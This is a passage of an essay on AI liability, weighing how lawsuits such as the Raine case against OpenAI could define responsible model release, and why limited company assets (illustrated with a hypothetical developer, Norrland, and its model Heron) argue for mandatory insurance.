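Courts could gradually give "responsible" a more definite meaning. A judge who has to decide whether a week of testing was enough cannot leave the answer to the company's values. Other developers would learn from each ruling which precautions they are likely to need, and courts could raise the standard as testing improves, without a new law. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents. If the Raine case went to trial, the public might learn what OpenAI's testers had asked for and why they did not get it.

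Litigation is slow, however. The Raines filed their complaint 15 months after the launch of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has released many newer models since then. Companies often settle the cases they expect to lose, which compensates the victims but leaves no ruling for others to follow. Courts also consider a release only if it hurt someone who can identify the cause and afford to sue. Fraudsters could use a downloaded copy of Heron against thousands of people without any of them learning which model it was.

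Liability protects least against the largest disasters. If Norrland is worth €200 million and Heron contributes to a €1 billion fraud, the victims can recover at most a fifth of their losses from the company. Any harm above €200 million costs Norrland nothing extra, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Countries with nuclear power deal with a similar problem by requiring plant operators to carry insurance or other financial security. An insurer that had to pay for Heron's failures would want to see the test results before setting a price, and could refuse to cover the release. Neither California nor New York requires AI developers to have such cover.
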